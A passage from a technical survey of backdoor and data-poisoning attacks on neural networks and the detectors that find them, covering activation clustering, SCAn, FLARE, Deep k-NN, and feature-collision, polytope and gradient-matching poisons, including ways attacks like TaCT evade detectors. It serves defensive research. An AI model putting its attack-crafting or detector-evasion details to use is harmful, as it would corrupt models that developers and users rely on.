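The standard detector of this kind comes from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They reasoned that a backdoored network gives clean and poisoned images the same label for different reasons. It classifies a real speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, and a poisoned stop sign by the features of stop signs together with the sticker. The activations should reflect this difference. The method has four steps:

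1. Train a network on the suspect data, record each example's representation at the last hidden layer, and sort the representations by label.
2. Reduce each representation to ten numbers.
3. Split each class into two clusters with k-means.
4. Decide which of the two clusters, if either, is poison.

The second step is there because distances become less informative in very high dimensions. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data least resemble a bell curve. It worked better than principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance and can discard the direction that separates the groups. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) describes a simulated mixture in 15 dimensions where the first two principal components show no groups and the last component is needed to see them. Independent component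 analysis may not avoid this problem entirely, since common implementations begin by dropping the directions with little variance.

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, activation clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, which is worse than calling every image clean. On traffic signs, activation clustering made no errors with 15% or 33% of the class poisoned. It also made no errors on film reviews, where the attack added the word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

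Chen and colleagues also tested whether natural variety within a class would mislead k-means. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and the method still sorted 99.9% of the samples correctly. They suspect this worked because the network had to learn to tell a 4 from a 7 but had no reason to tell a 7 from an 8. A class with strong subgroups that survive training would be a harder test. All these attacks used wrong labels and poisoned at least a tenth of the class, which makes the poison easier to separate with k-means.

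### Deciding which cluster is poison

K-means returns two clusters whether or not a class contains poison, so the result depends on the rule in the fourth step. Chen and colleagues proposed three rules.

The rule that needs the least computation compares cluster sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious. The defender has to assume a maximum poison fraction and flags a cluster if its share of the class falls below that fraction.

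Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. For one example, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the other cluster. Its silhouette value is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

An example with $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ has a value of 0.6. A value near 0 means the example lies on the border between the clusters, and a negative value means it is closer to the other cluster. The score of a class is the average over its examples. By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.5 indicates reasonable clusters and an average between 0.25 and 0.5 indicates weak ones, though high-dimensional data tend to score lower. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

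The third rule, exclusionary reclassification, removes a cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data, and uses that network to classify the removed examples. The cluster's score is the number of removed examples that receive their given label divided by the number that receive the most common other label. A cluster that scores below 1 counts as poison.

These are the results for six of the ten classes that Chen and colleagues analysed, each with and without poison:

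| Class | Smaller cluster: poisoned | Clean | Silhouette: poisoned | Clean | Reclassification: poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8.4 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 5.8 |
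| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 315.5 |

No silhouette threshold gets every class right, because warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. The size rule works only if the limit lies between 29% and 30%. Reclassification separates all the cases by a wide margin, but it requires extra training runs and relies on the poisons having wrong labels. If a clean-label poison formed a perfect cluster, the new network would often predict the labels its points already have, and the cluster would pass as clean.

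A person can also inspect a summary of each cluster. Averaging the images in one cluster labelled as speed-limit signs produced a recognisable stop sign with a sticker. For the reviews, the most characteristic words of the smaller cluster included the trigger, "good" and "fun", although the reviews were labelled negative. Inspecting summaries takes far less work than checking images one at a time, but it too depends mostly on visibly wrong labels.

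*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) shows how much a size rule can affect detection. Its detector flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of its class. In tests on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned 10% of the whole training set and put all the poison in one class. The poison made up 28% of the target class in the X-ray test, and in each of five runs the detector found 466 to 471 of the 471 poisoned images without flagging a clean one. On CIFAR-10, the poison made up 50% of the target class, and the detector flagged nothing in any run, while the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time.

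Tamang did not examine the suppressed clusters, so k-means itself might have failed. But *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested another implementation of activation clustering against the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10, also with 10% of the training set poisoned. That implementation found 99.5% of the poisons, which suggests that the size rule caused the failure in Tamang's test. Spectral scores also failed in that test, as expected when poisons make up half of the class, because the poisoned and clean examples are then equally far from the class mean.

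Half a class is a lot of poisoned images on CIFAR-10, but fewer in a dataset with rare classes. If a class has 450 clean images, adding 250 poisoned ones is enough to exceed the 35% limit.

The same rule also raised false alarms. In five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data that differed only in their random seed, it flagged nothing in three, but 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. Hou and colleagues' implementation flagged 7.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images. *SCRUB-FL* has no size limit and treats the smaller cluster of every class as suspect. This would mark between 30% and 47% of the examples in the clean classes that Chen and colleagues tested, although *SCRUB-FL* uses its suspects to train a generative network.

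### SCAn: comparing a class with other classes

One way to interpret a split is to measure how much clean classes benefit from being split. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a detector on this idea in *Demon in the Variant*, after devising an attack that defeats activation clustering.

The paper that introduced the TaCT attack first examined why ordinary backdoors form clusters. In its tests, the network gave the attacker's label to at least 98.7% of random images that carried the trigger but belonged to none of the classes. The trigger largely determined the representation, whatever else was in the image. TaCT weakens this effect with cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then has to learn that the trigger matters only on images from one source class, so more of the image's content remains in the representation.

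The attack needs few cover images. In a training set of German traffic signs with 2% attack images and 0.1% cover images, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the source class and 12.1% of images from other classes. In a plot of the two main directions of variance, the poisons now lay among the clean images.

The detector, SCAn, treats each representation as the sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + e$$

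The vector $\mu_t$ is the same for every image in class $t$. The variation $e$ covers things like lighting, pose or facial expression. SCAn assumes that $e$ has the same Gaussian distribution in every class, with covariance $S$, and estimates $S$ from a small set of clean images drawn from many classes. A poisoned class should then have two centres, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, with the same variation around each.

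For each class, SCAn starts from a random division into two groups and alternates between estimating the centres and reassigning images, measuring distance relative to $S$. It then applies a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are with two centres and with one. The statistic is

$$J_t = \sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^\top S^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j})^\top S^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\Big]$$

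where $\mu_j$ is the centre of the group to which $r$ belongs. In other words, $J_t$ measures how much closer the images are to their centre when the class has two centres. A second centre nearly always helps a little, so SCAn looks for classes where it helps far more than usual. It measures each class's distance from the median, divides by the typical distance, and flags the class if the result exceeds about 7.4.

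Because the classes share one estimate of variation, poisons in one class have little influence on it, and images from other classes improve the estimate for classes with few images. Measuring distance relative to $S$ also has the same effect as whitening, so large natural variation no longer hides a gap. In the earlier example with dark and bright backgrounds, k-means with ordinary distances would split the class by background. Relative to $S$, splitting off the poisons gives a $J$ of about 29,000, compared with about 3,200 for halving a clean class in the ideal case.

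Tang and colleagues tested TaCT on 1,376 models trained on traffic signs and 320 trained on CIFAR-10. With each detector set to catch 95% of the poisoned classes, activation clustering also flagged 77.5% of the clean traffic-sign classes and 21.1% of the clean CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 0.15% and none for SCAn. Neither detector flagged any clean classes when tested against ordinary backdoors. SCAn's result on CIFAR-10 gives some support to its assumption that classes share the same variation, which seems more natural for faces or traffic signs than for a mixture of birds and trucks.

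The main tests used clean data equal to 10% of the training set, but 0.3% was enough against a single trigger. SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned. Detecting attacks on many classes at once requires more clean data, because these attacks raise the median. With 1%, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when there were eight triggers, while 18% was enough when the attack targeted 21 of the 43 traffic-sign classes.

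SCAn also gave a promising result on feature collisions. When Tang and colleagues altered 70 dog photographs to collide with fish, $J$ was much higher for the dog class than for the fish class. However, the altered photographs also contained a faint overlay of the target fish, which may have made them easier to detect. SCAn's usual test could not have flagged either class, because with only two classes both values of $J$ are equally far from the median.

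### Which layer to examine

Activation clustering and SCAn examine one layer near the output. Hou and colleagues found that poisons may be separate in some layers but not in others. They studied attacks with more than one target label. In an all-to-all attack, triggered images from each class receive the label of the next class. In an untargeted attack, triggered images receive random labels.

In two-dimensional plots of an all-to-all attack with a patch as its trigger, the poisons formed a separate group at layers 6 and 10 but were less separate in deeper layers. This is probably because the last layers arrange images by output label, while earlier layers still represent the patch. With a trigger that slightly warps the image, the poisons were not clearly separate in most layers. Such plots can distort distances, but the detection results are consistent with them. Activation clustering found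 less than 1% of the poisons in each of 14 all-to-all and untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, while flagging about 10% of the clean images.

The FLARE detector combines all the hidden layers. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, and FLARE takes the most unusual value from each map, judged against that map's typical mean and variance. It joins these values into one long vector, compresses the vectors, and clusters the whole training set at once, without sorting by label. Because the last layers would divide the clean images by class, FLARE drops layers from the end until the clean majority stays in one cluster.

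FLARE uses density to decide which cluster is poison, since poisons with a shared trigger should be more tightly packed than natural images. It gradually raises the density needed for points to count as one cluster, and flags whichever of the two main clusters stays whole over the wider range of densities.

FLARE found at least 95% of the poisons in 21 of 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 80.5% in the other, and flagged at most 0.27% of clean images. It caught a clean-label backdoor for which activation clustering found no poisons. It also found 92.1% of the poisons in an attack designed to reduce the separation between poisoned and clean images. These results depend on the threshold for deciding whether the clean images form one cluster. Raising it from the default of 0.02 to 0.05 increased the false positive rate from 0% to 33.9% for the clean-label backdoor and to 40.7% for an all-to-all attack.

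### Clustering speech without labels

Another option is to form the clusters without using labels at any stage, and to use the labels only afterwards. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) did this for one-second recordings of spoken commands, because the attacker may have changed the labels. In the main test, the attacker added a quiet clap to recordings of words other than "left" and relabelled them "left".

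They trained a self-supervised network on the poisoned recordings and used k-means to divide the representations into 1,000 clusters. In each cluster they kept the recordings with the most common label and discarded the rest. They then applied a projection that sharpens the differences between labels and ran a second round. Together, the two rounds removed 99.72% of the poisons and 5.5% of the clean data. The attack success rate fell from 99.75% to 0.25%.

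Activation clustering removed only 4.23% of the poisons but 24.39% of the clean data. Thebaud and colleagues suggest that a quiet sound mixed into the whole signal may be harder to detect than a patch on an image. Another possible explanation is that about 60% of the "left" class was poison, with 5,407 poisoned recordings and 3,577 genuine ones. Even if k-means had separated the two groups perfectly, a rule that flags the smaller cluster would have removed the genuine recordings.

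The label-free method has the opposite weakness. When the clap was five times as loud, it removed only 0.02% of the poisons, and the attack succeeded 99.51% of the time. The network probably grouped these recordings by the clap instead of the word, which gave the poisons clusters to themselves. "Left" was the most common label in those clusters, so the filter kept them.

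## Clean-label poisons and feature collision

A defender can find poisoned images by looking for wrong labels, and Turner and colleagues showed that this can take little effort. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, including 100 mislabelled backdoor poisons, by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst-fitting images contained about 20 of the poisons, whereas 300 random images would contain fewer than one on average. Anyone who looked through the worst-fitting images could see that these poisons were mislabelled.

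The last step of this procedure fails on clean-label poisons. A poison may fit its label badly according to the classifier, but a person who checks it sees a frog labelled "frog" and keeps it. The anomaly is that the image shows a frog while its representation lies among those of airplanes. Feature collision creates this mismatch deliberately.

### The objective

The attacker starts with two images. The target $t$ is the image that the model should misclassify, such as a particular photograph of an airplane, and the attacker never alters it. The base $b$ is an image from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target, such as a frog. Shafahi and colleagues define the poison $p$ as the image $x$ that minimises

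$$\|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the representation of $x$ at the layer before the output. The first term is the squared distance between the representations of the poison and the target, and a small value means that they collide. The second term is the squared distance between the poison and the base in pixels. It keeps the poison looking like a frog, so that "frog" remains the correct label. The number β sets the balance between the two.

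Both terms can be small at once because a network can amplify a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the representation. Attacks that alter an image at test time exploit the same weakness.

The second term discourages visible changes but does not rule them out. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated the original attack in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* and found that it could distort images visibly, in one case leaving a cat unrecognisable. Many later experiments use a fixed limit on the change to each pixel instead. When Schwarzschild and colleagues applied the same strict limit to four clean-label attacks, all four became less effective, so success rates are hard to compare between experiments with different limits.

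### Frogs and airplanes in two dimensions

Suppose a representation has only two numbers. The training set has 5,000 frogs around (0, 0) and 5,000 airplanes around (10, 0). Both groups have a bell-shaped spread with a variance of 1 in each direction. The target is an airplane at (9, 0). The attacker adds one poison, labelled "frog", at (8.8, 0).

By the covariance formula, this poison adds about 8.8²/5,000, or 0.015, to the variance of the frogs along the line between the classes. The variance of 5,000 clean frogs would differ by about 0.02 from one random sample to the next, so a test of the class's variance cannot detect the poison. K-means would miss it too, since splitting it off reduces the average squared distance by only 0.015, compared with 0.64 for cutting the frogs in half.

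The poison's neighbours are much more informative. The poison is labelled "frog", but the images around it are all airplanes. About 1,100 of them lie within a distance of 1 from it, while the nearest frog is about 5 away.

In this tidy example, the poison's distance from the mean of the frogs would also expose it, because a clean frog is unlikely to lie 8.8 standard deviations away. Real classes are less compact. When Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) removed the 1% of images in each class farthest from the class mean, they caught only 395 of 800 feature-collision poisons (*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*).

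### How the boundary moves

Before the attack, the boundary between the two classes is midway between them, where the first coordinate is 5. The poison lies on the airplane side but has the label "frog", so training can reduce the poison's loss by moving the boundary past it. In two dimensions, however, moving the boundary to 8.9 would put about 14% of the airplanes on the frog side, so training would probably leave the poison misclassified.

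A real representation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which allows the boundary to tilt. Suppose a peculiarity of the target photograph separates it from all other images by 10 units in a third direction. The poison's representation nearly matches the target's, so it shares this peculiarity. If the boundary tilts by 23 degrees in this direction, it stays at 5 for ordinary images but moves to about 9.2 for images with the peculiarity. The poison at 8.8 is now on the frog side, and so is the target at 9. The other airplanes stay on the same side of the boundary as before, so overall accuracy hardly changes.

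Shafahi and colleagues measured an average rotation of 23 degrees in their trials with dogs and fish, which kept the feature extractor (all the layers before the last) fixed. The retrained model assigned the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. An earlier method had succeeded in 57% of trials on the same task.

The attack succeeded every time partly because the last layer could fit every training image, including the poison. It had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images. Shafahi and colleagues caution that such an attack will not generally have a perfect success rate.

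### When every layer learns

If the victim retrains all the layers, training can move the poison in feature space instead of moving the boundary. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, which started from a trained network, the single frog poison moved back among the frogs. The boundary did not move, and the target stayed with the airplanes.

A feature collision exploits a flaw in the early layers, which give an image of a frog the representation of an airplane. Training on the poison with its correct label tends to repair that flaw, so the attacker's objective and the training objective conflict.

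Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by using many poisons made from different base images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. The network then did not learn features that separated all the poisons from the target, and the target moved with them into the base images' class. With 50 poisons, a chosen bird was classified as a dog in about 60% of trials. For airplanes classified as frogs, the success rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the airplanes the network was least confident about. The boundary again turned by a fraction of a degree at most.

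This changes what a defender can expect to see after training. With a fixed feature extractor, the poison stays among the airplanes and the decision boundary bends around it. When all the layers learn, a successful attack can leave the poisons among the frogs, with the target beside them. The defender cannot look for the target among the frogs because it is not in the training set.

### Surrounding the target

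Attackers may not know which feature extractor the victim uses, and a poison that lies close to the target in one network's representation space may be far from it in another's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that an attack can fail even when the extractor is known, because the decision boundary can pass between the target and the poisons even if the poisons are the target's nearest neighbours.

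Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, places several poisons around the target. In the two-dimensional example, two poisons labelled "frog" could lie at (9, 3) and (9, −3), with the target halfway between them at (9, 0). A linear classifier's score at a midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends, so if it classifies both poisons as frogs, it must classify the target as a frog too.

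Zhu and colleagues proved more generally that a linear classifier that labels all the poisons "frog" is guaranteed to label the target "frog" too if and only if the target's representation is a weighted average of the poisons' representations, with no negative weights. The set of all such averages is the convex polytope.

The poisons can therefore be farther from the target than many clean airplanes are. This looser requirement also leaves fewer visible traces. When Zhu and colleagues made photographs of hooks collide with a fish in several networks at once, parts of the fish appeared in the photographs, but the polytope poisons showed almost no such pattern. In tests with five poisons among 500 training images, feature collision succeeded at most half the time on each of eight victim networks, while the polytope attack succeeded nearly half the time or more on most of them.

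Once the target is just inside the polytope, the polytope attack's objective does not reward moving it further in. A small difference between the attacker's network and the victim's can then leave the target outside. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) fixed this in *Bullseye Polytope* by requiring the target to lie at the mean of the poisons. The success rate rose by about 7 percentage points when the victim retrained only the last layer, and by up to 27 points when it retrained the whole network. To check that centring was responsible, they tried nine uneven weightings of the poisons, and those closer to even generally worked better.

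An attacker can use the same approach to target the mean of several photographs of one object. Using five views of a car instead of one raised the success rate on unseen views by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50%. Attacks that target only one photograph can be fragile. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%.

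Surrounding poisons are less uniform than colliding ones. Their mean lies near the target, but an individual poison may be some distance away. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) compared images using statistics from many layers of a fixed feature extractor. Poisons that affected the model lay in the region of the target's class, while those that had no effect overlapped with clean images of their own class.

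### Matching a gradient instead of a representation

Gradient matching doesn't need a feature collision. During training, each example's gradient determines how it pushes the network's parameters to reduce its own loss. If the attacker could add the target to the training data with the label "frog", its gradient would push the network towards classifying it as a frog. The attacker can't do that, but can slightly alter real images of frogs so that their average gradient points in nearly the same direction. As the victim's network learns to classify these images, it also learns to classify the target as a frog.

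Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) proved in *Witches' Brew* that each training step reduces the loss on the target with its false label if the two gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. The attacker can only align the gradients for one set of parameters, so the proof does not guarantee that the alignment will last. In their experiment with a ResNet-18, the alignment stayed positive on average throughout training on poisoned data but became negative during training on clean data.

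The gradient covers every layer's parameters, so the method suits victims who train from scratch. Geiping and colleagues compared objectives within the same attack procedure, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. On a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 3.75% for the bullseye objective and 1.25% for feature collision. On a six-layer network, with a looser limit on pixel changes, the rates were 86%, 79% and 53%. A shallow network may have less capacity to separate the poisons from the target, which would make a collision more likely to persist through training.

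Gradient matching also worked on a larger dataset, ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. When 0.05% of the images were poisoned, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18.

Geiping and colleagues measured the poisons' distances from the centre of their own class and from the target in the victim's trained network. The poisons were distributed like clean images, with no sign of a collision. An effective clean-label poison therefore need not lie near its target in the final representation. The result doesn't show where the poisons would lie in a network trained on other data. Even a poison that collides with its target can return to its own class once every layer has been trained on it.

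### What the attacker needs to know

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested these attacks under common conditions, with a strict limit on pixel changes and randomly chosen targets. Some victims trained only a last layer on top of a fixed extractor, which the attacker either knew or did not. Others trained the whole network from scratch. These are the success rates, with Tiny ImageNet as a second collection of small photographs:

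| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unknown extractor | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |

The attacker optimises the poison to collide with the target under a particular extractor $f$. If the victim uses a different extractor, unknown to the attacker, the two representations may no longer match. Training from scratch adds a further obstacle, because the victim's extractor then learns from the correctly labelled poison and can learn features that separate the poison from the target.

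The bullseye result on Tiny ImageNet is an exception to this pattern and shows that training from scratch does not always defeat a polytope attack. However, it comes from only 25 trials, and the attacker and the victim used the same type of network.

The extractor's training data also matters. When Aghakhani and colleagues prepared their poisons with networks that had no training images in common with the victim's extractor, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, even though all the images came from CIFAR-10.

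Even with a known extractor, feature collision had a far lower success rate in the table than in the trials with dogs and fish. The conditions differed in several ways, including the limit on pixel changes and whether training used random crops and flips. In a separate test, adding crops and flips to a reconstruction of the original CIFAR-10 experiment lowered the success rate from 92% to 51%. In the corresponding test of the convex polytope attack, the rate fell from 88% to 19%.

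More recent tests by Han and colleagues follow a similar pattern. With a known, fixed feature extractor and no defence, feature collision succeeded in 15–35% of trials and bullseye polytope in 95–100%. Gradient matching, also without a defence, succeeded in 75–100% of trials against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The table gives a much lower 26% for gradient matching, but that figure is an average over three types of network, and the attacker prepared the poisons on only one of them.

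It is realistic to assume that the attacker knows the extractor when victims build on public models. *DPOison-VL* (2026) makes a similar assumption about models that process both images and text. It studies training on pairs of responses, with one marked as better. The attacker alters the image, but the preferred response is in fact better, so a person checking the pair would find nothing wrong with the label.

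### Correct labels with a trigger

Clean-label backdoors have no single target image for the poisons to approach or surround, because the attacker wants the error to occur on any image with the trigger. Turner and colleagues used two methods to make their bird photographs hard to classify. One uses an image generator to move each photograph part of the way towards another class. The other makes small pixel changes that increase the loss of a separately trained network.

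Before a network learns the trigger, its representations of these altered birds may lie away from those of ordinary birds because the altered birds' usual features are less reliable. Once it has learned the trigger, their representations also share whatever the trigger adds, which may explain why SPECTRE could find all 125 of them. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that hidden-trigger poisons combine this approach with feature collision by giving ordinary-looking images representations close to those of images with a trigger.

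An attacker can also choose which images to poison instead of making them harder to classify. According to Han and colleagues, the Wicked Oddities attack keeps a fixed trigger and selects the images of the class that contribute more to the attack than others. With 10% of the class poisoned and no defence, its three versions succeeded between 90% and 94% of the time.

*Narcissus* (2022) optimises the trigger itself, using only examples of the class the attacker wants the model to predict. The resulting pattern pushes a network's output strongly towards that class. If the class is "bird", adding the trigger to a bird image should make it look more typical of birds to the network, whereas Turner and colleagues made their birds less typical. The *Narcissus* poisons made up 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in CIFAR-10.

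Such a poison may show no mismatch in an extractor that has not trained on it, since it looks like a bird and its representation may lie among those of birds. A network trained on the poisoned data can still reveal it. In tests by Han and colleagues, activation clustering lowered the success rate of *Narcissus* from 91% to 4%, but the retrained model's accuracy also fell from 95% to 90%.

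## Testing an example against its neighbours

In the two-dimensional example, the poisoned frog could be detected because its neighbours were all airplanes. A detector can run the same check on every image in a training set by comparing each image's label with the labels of the images whose representations are most similar. This check can catch a single poison, whereas detectors that measure spread or look for clusters need a group of poisons large enough to change the shape of the class.

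### A vote among the nearest images

Peri and colleagues built this check into a detector called Deep k-NN, short for "k nearest neighbours":

1. Pass every training image through a network and record its representation at the layer before the output.
2. For each image, find the k other images whose representations are closest in straight-line distance.
3. Find the most common label among those k images.
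4. Remove the image if its own label is a different one. In a tie, keep it.

The only setting is k, and a small value can fail because poisons that lie close together support one another in the vote. Suppose n poisons labelled "frog" crowd around one airplane, with only airplanes beyond them. Each poison has at most n − 1 neighbours labelled "frog", namely the other poisons. The remaining k − (n − 1) neighbours are airplanes, and they win the vote if

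$$k - (n-1) > n-1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k > 2n-2$$

Peri and colleagues recommend the slightly stricter rule k > 2n. With n = 5 poisons and k = 11, a poison has at most four neighbours labelled "frog" and at least seven labelled "airplane", so the detector removes it. With k = 5, the four other poisons would outnumber the single airplane. The stricter rule also works if one genuine frog is among the neighbours, since "airplane" labels would still outnumber "frog" labels six to five.

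The calculation assumes that the neighbourhood contains only two classes. If the seven other neighbours were three airplanes, two birds and two ships, "frog" would be the most common label with four votes, and the poisoned example would stay in the training data. Peri and colleagues report that this rarely matters, because the representations are well grouped by class and a neighbourhood usually contains only two labels.

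A defender does not know n, but can choose a k large enough for any plausible attack. The upper limit on k comes from clean images. In a class of N images, each has at most N − 1 neighbours with its own label, so once k exceeds about 2N, an adjacent class can contribute all of its N images and outvote them. In the experiments, accuracy fell slightly when k was more than twice the class size and sharply beyond four times. Peri and colleagues recommend a k of between one and two class sizes. For CIFAR-10, k would be at least 5,000, which satisfies the rule for up to 2,499 poisons.

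A target from a small class may have too few genuine neighbours to outvote the poisons. The defence stopped fewer attacks when the target's class was less than about 70% as large as the others, but duplicating that class's images until all classes were the same size restored nearly perfect results.

### The original tests

Peri and colleagues first tested Deep k-NN on feature collisions in CIFAR-10. They made 16 sets of 50 poisons using a small network already trained on clean data, and set k to 5,000. They then tested it on the convex polytope attack, which places poisons around the target. For this test they used 102 sets of five poisons, each in a fine-tuning set of 500 images (50 per class), and set k to 50.

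| Detector | Collision poisons found (of 800) | Clean images removed | Polytope poisons found (of 510) | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 | 0.6% | 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from the class mean | 395 | 1.0% | 509 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 | 1.0% | 114 | 7.1% |
| Random removal | 84 | 10.0% | 47 | 10.0% |

A one-class SVM draws a boundary around most of the examples in each class and flags those outside it. Like distance from the class mean, it uses only one class at a time, so it can't detect that an unusual frog image is surrounded by airplane images.

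Every attack in both tests failed after Deep k-NN was applied, but the detector removed more clean images than poisons. In the collision test, it removed 0.6% of the clean images, or about 300 for each set of 50 poisons. In the polytope test, it removed about 21 clean images for every five poisons, although accuracy stayed at 93.9%.

The distance test did nearly as well on the five polytope poisons partly because they made up a tenth of their class, and the test removed the farthest tenth. Aghakhani and colleagues later tried 25 bullseye poisons, which surround the target more evenly. Even after the distance test removed 40% of the data, the attack succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 75% without a defence.

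The same experiments independently test the rule for k. With five bullseye poisons, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without a defence, 14.75% with k = 4 and never with k = 10. With ten poisons, the success rate was still 26.5% at k = 10, and reducing it to 0.25% required k = 22, where about two thirds of the removed images were clean.

Aghakhani and colleagues also identified two situations in which the vote fails. The first is when the poisons outnumber the images in the target's class, which lets most of the poisons pass. The second is when the target belongs to no class in the training set, as with a flower that the attacker wants the model to classify as a ship, because no class then surrounds the poisons and outvotes them. Setting k = 50 completely stopped the attack on ordinary targets, but the attack on flowers still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it required a k above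 150 and the removal of more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

An attacker who expects a small k can add extra poisons to win the vote. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses this crowding to detect them. The attack it studies packs poisons close together near the mean of another class. The detector compares the label of an image's k nearest neighbours with the label of its 2k nearest, and flags the image if the two differ. By the count above, this works only if k is between roughly n and 2n. With a larger k, the other class would dominate both neighbourhoods and their labels would agree.

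### Neighbours in a network that has learned the poison

The neighbours' vote depends on which network supplies the representations. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured this effect for FLIP, an attack that changes only the labels of training images. FLIP chooses the labels so that training on them imitates training on images with a trigger. With 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed, the trigger worked on 99.7% of test images from the source class.

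Dey and Islam scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label. They reported the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For an attack that makes the model classify dogs as cats, the AUROC was only 0.546 using the poisoned model's representations. It was 0.967 using representations from DINOv2, a public network trained without labels, and 0.995 using those from a network of the same type as the poisoned model but trained on correct labels.

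When a network trains on an image with a false label, it moves the image's representation towards those of other images with that label, so the label then matches those of its neighbours. As with collision poisons, the defender should therefore find neighbours using a network that has not trained on the suspect examples.

### Comparing an image with whole classes

The number of poisons matters less if a detector compares each image with the centre of every class instead of counting individual neighbours. De Gaspari and colleagues do this with measurements from many layers of a fixed, previously trained network. At every layer that normalises its values, they record the mean and variance of each feature map for the image. They calculate the same statistics for all images with label y, and measure the distance between image x and class y as

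$$d(x, y) = \sum_i \gamma_i \Big[\beta\, c\big(\mu_i(x), \mu_i(y)\big) + (1-\beta)\, c\big(\sigma_i^2(x), \sigma_i^2(y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the lists of means and variances at layer $i$, and $c$ is the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. The weight $\gamma_i$ sets the influence of layer $i$, and $\beta$ sets the influence of the means relative to the variances. The detector removes an image if its nearest class differs from its label.

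De Gaspari and colleagues tested this on a fine-tuning set with 50 images per class and a poison fraction of 14%. They counted only attacks that had worked without a defence and averaged the results over four types of network.

| Attack | Still successful after Deep k-NN | Still successful after the centre comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| Bullseye polytope | 66.1% | 4.2% |
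| Gradient matching | 47.7% | 4.0% |

The poison fraction probably explains much of Deep k-NN's poor result. At 14%, a set of 500 images contains 70 poisons but only 50 images from the target's class, so the poisons can win the nearest-neighbour vote.

Comparing class centres can still work when poisons outnumber the genuine examples with the same label. Suppose the genuine ships are at 0 on a line and the frogs are at 1. If there are 50 genuine ships, and 70 poisons labelled "ship" sit at the frogs' position, the centre of everything labelled "ship" moves to 0.58. The poisons are closer to the frogs' centre at 1, while the genuine ships are closer to 0.58, so the detector removes the poisons and keeps the ships.

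The method reduces accuracy by almost nothing, but it needs a trustworthy network from elsewhere, and De Gaspari and colleagues have applied it only to victims who build on such a network. Dey and Islam tried a similar comparison, using class centres, to defend against flipped labels. For one pair of classes it worked better than SPECTRE and removed 6% of the images, compared with SPECTRE's 20%. On three harder pairs it left about a quarter of the attack in place.

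### Isolation in gradient space

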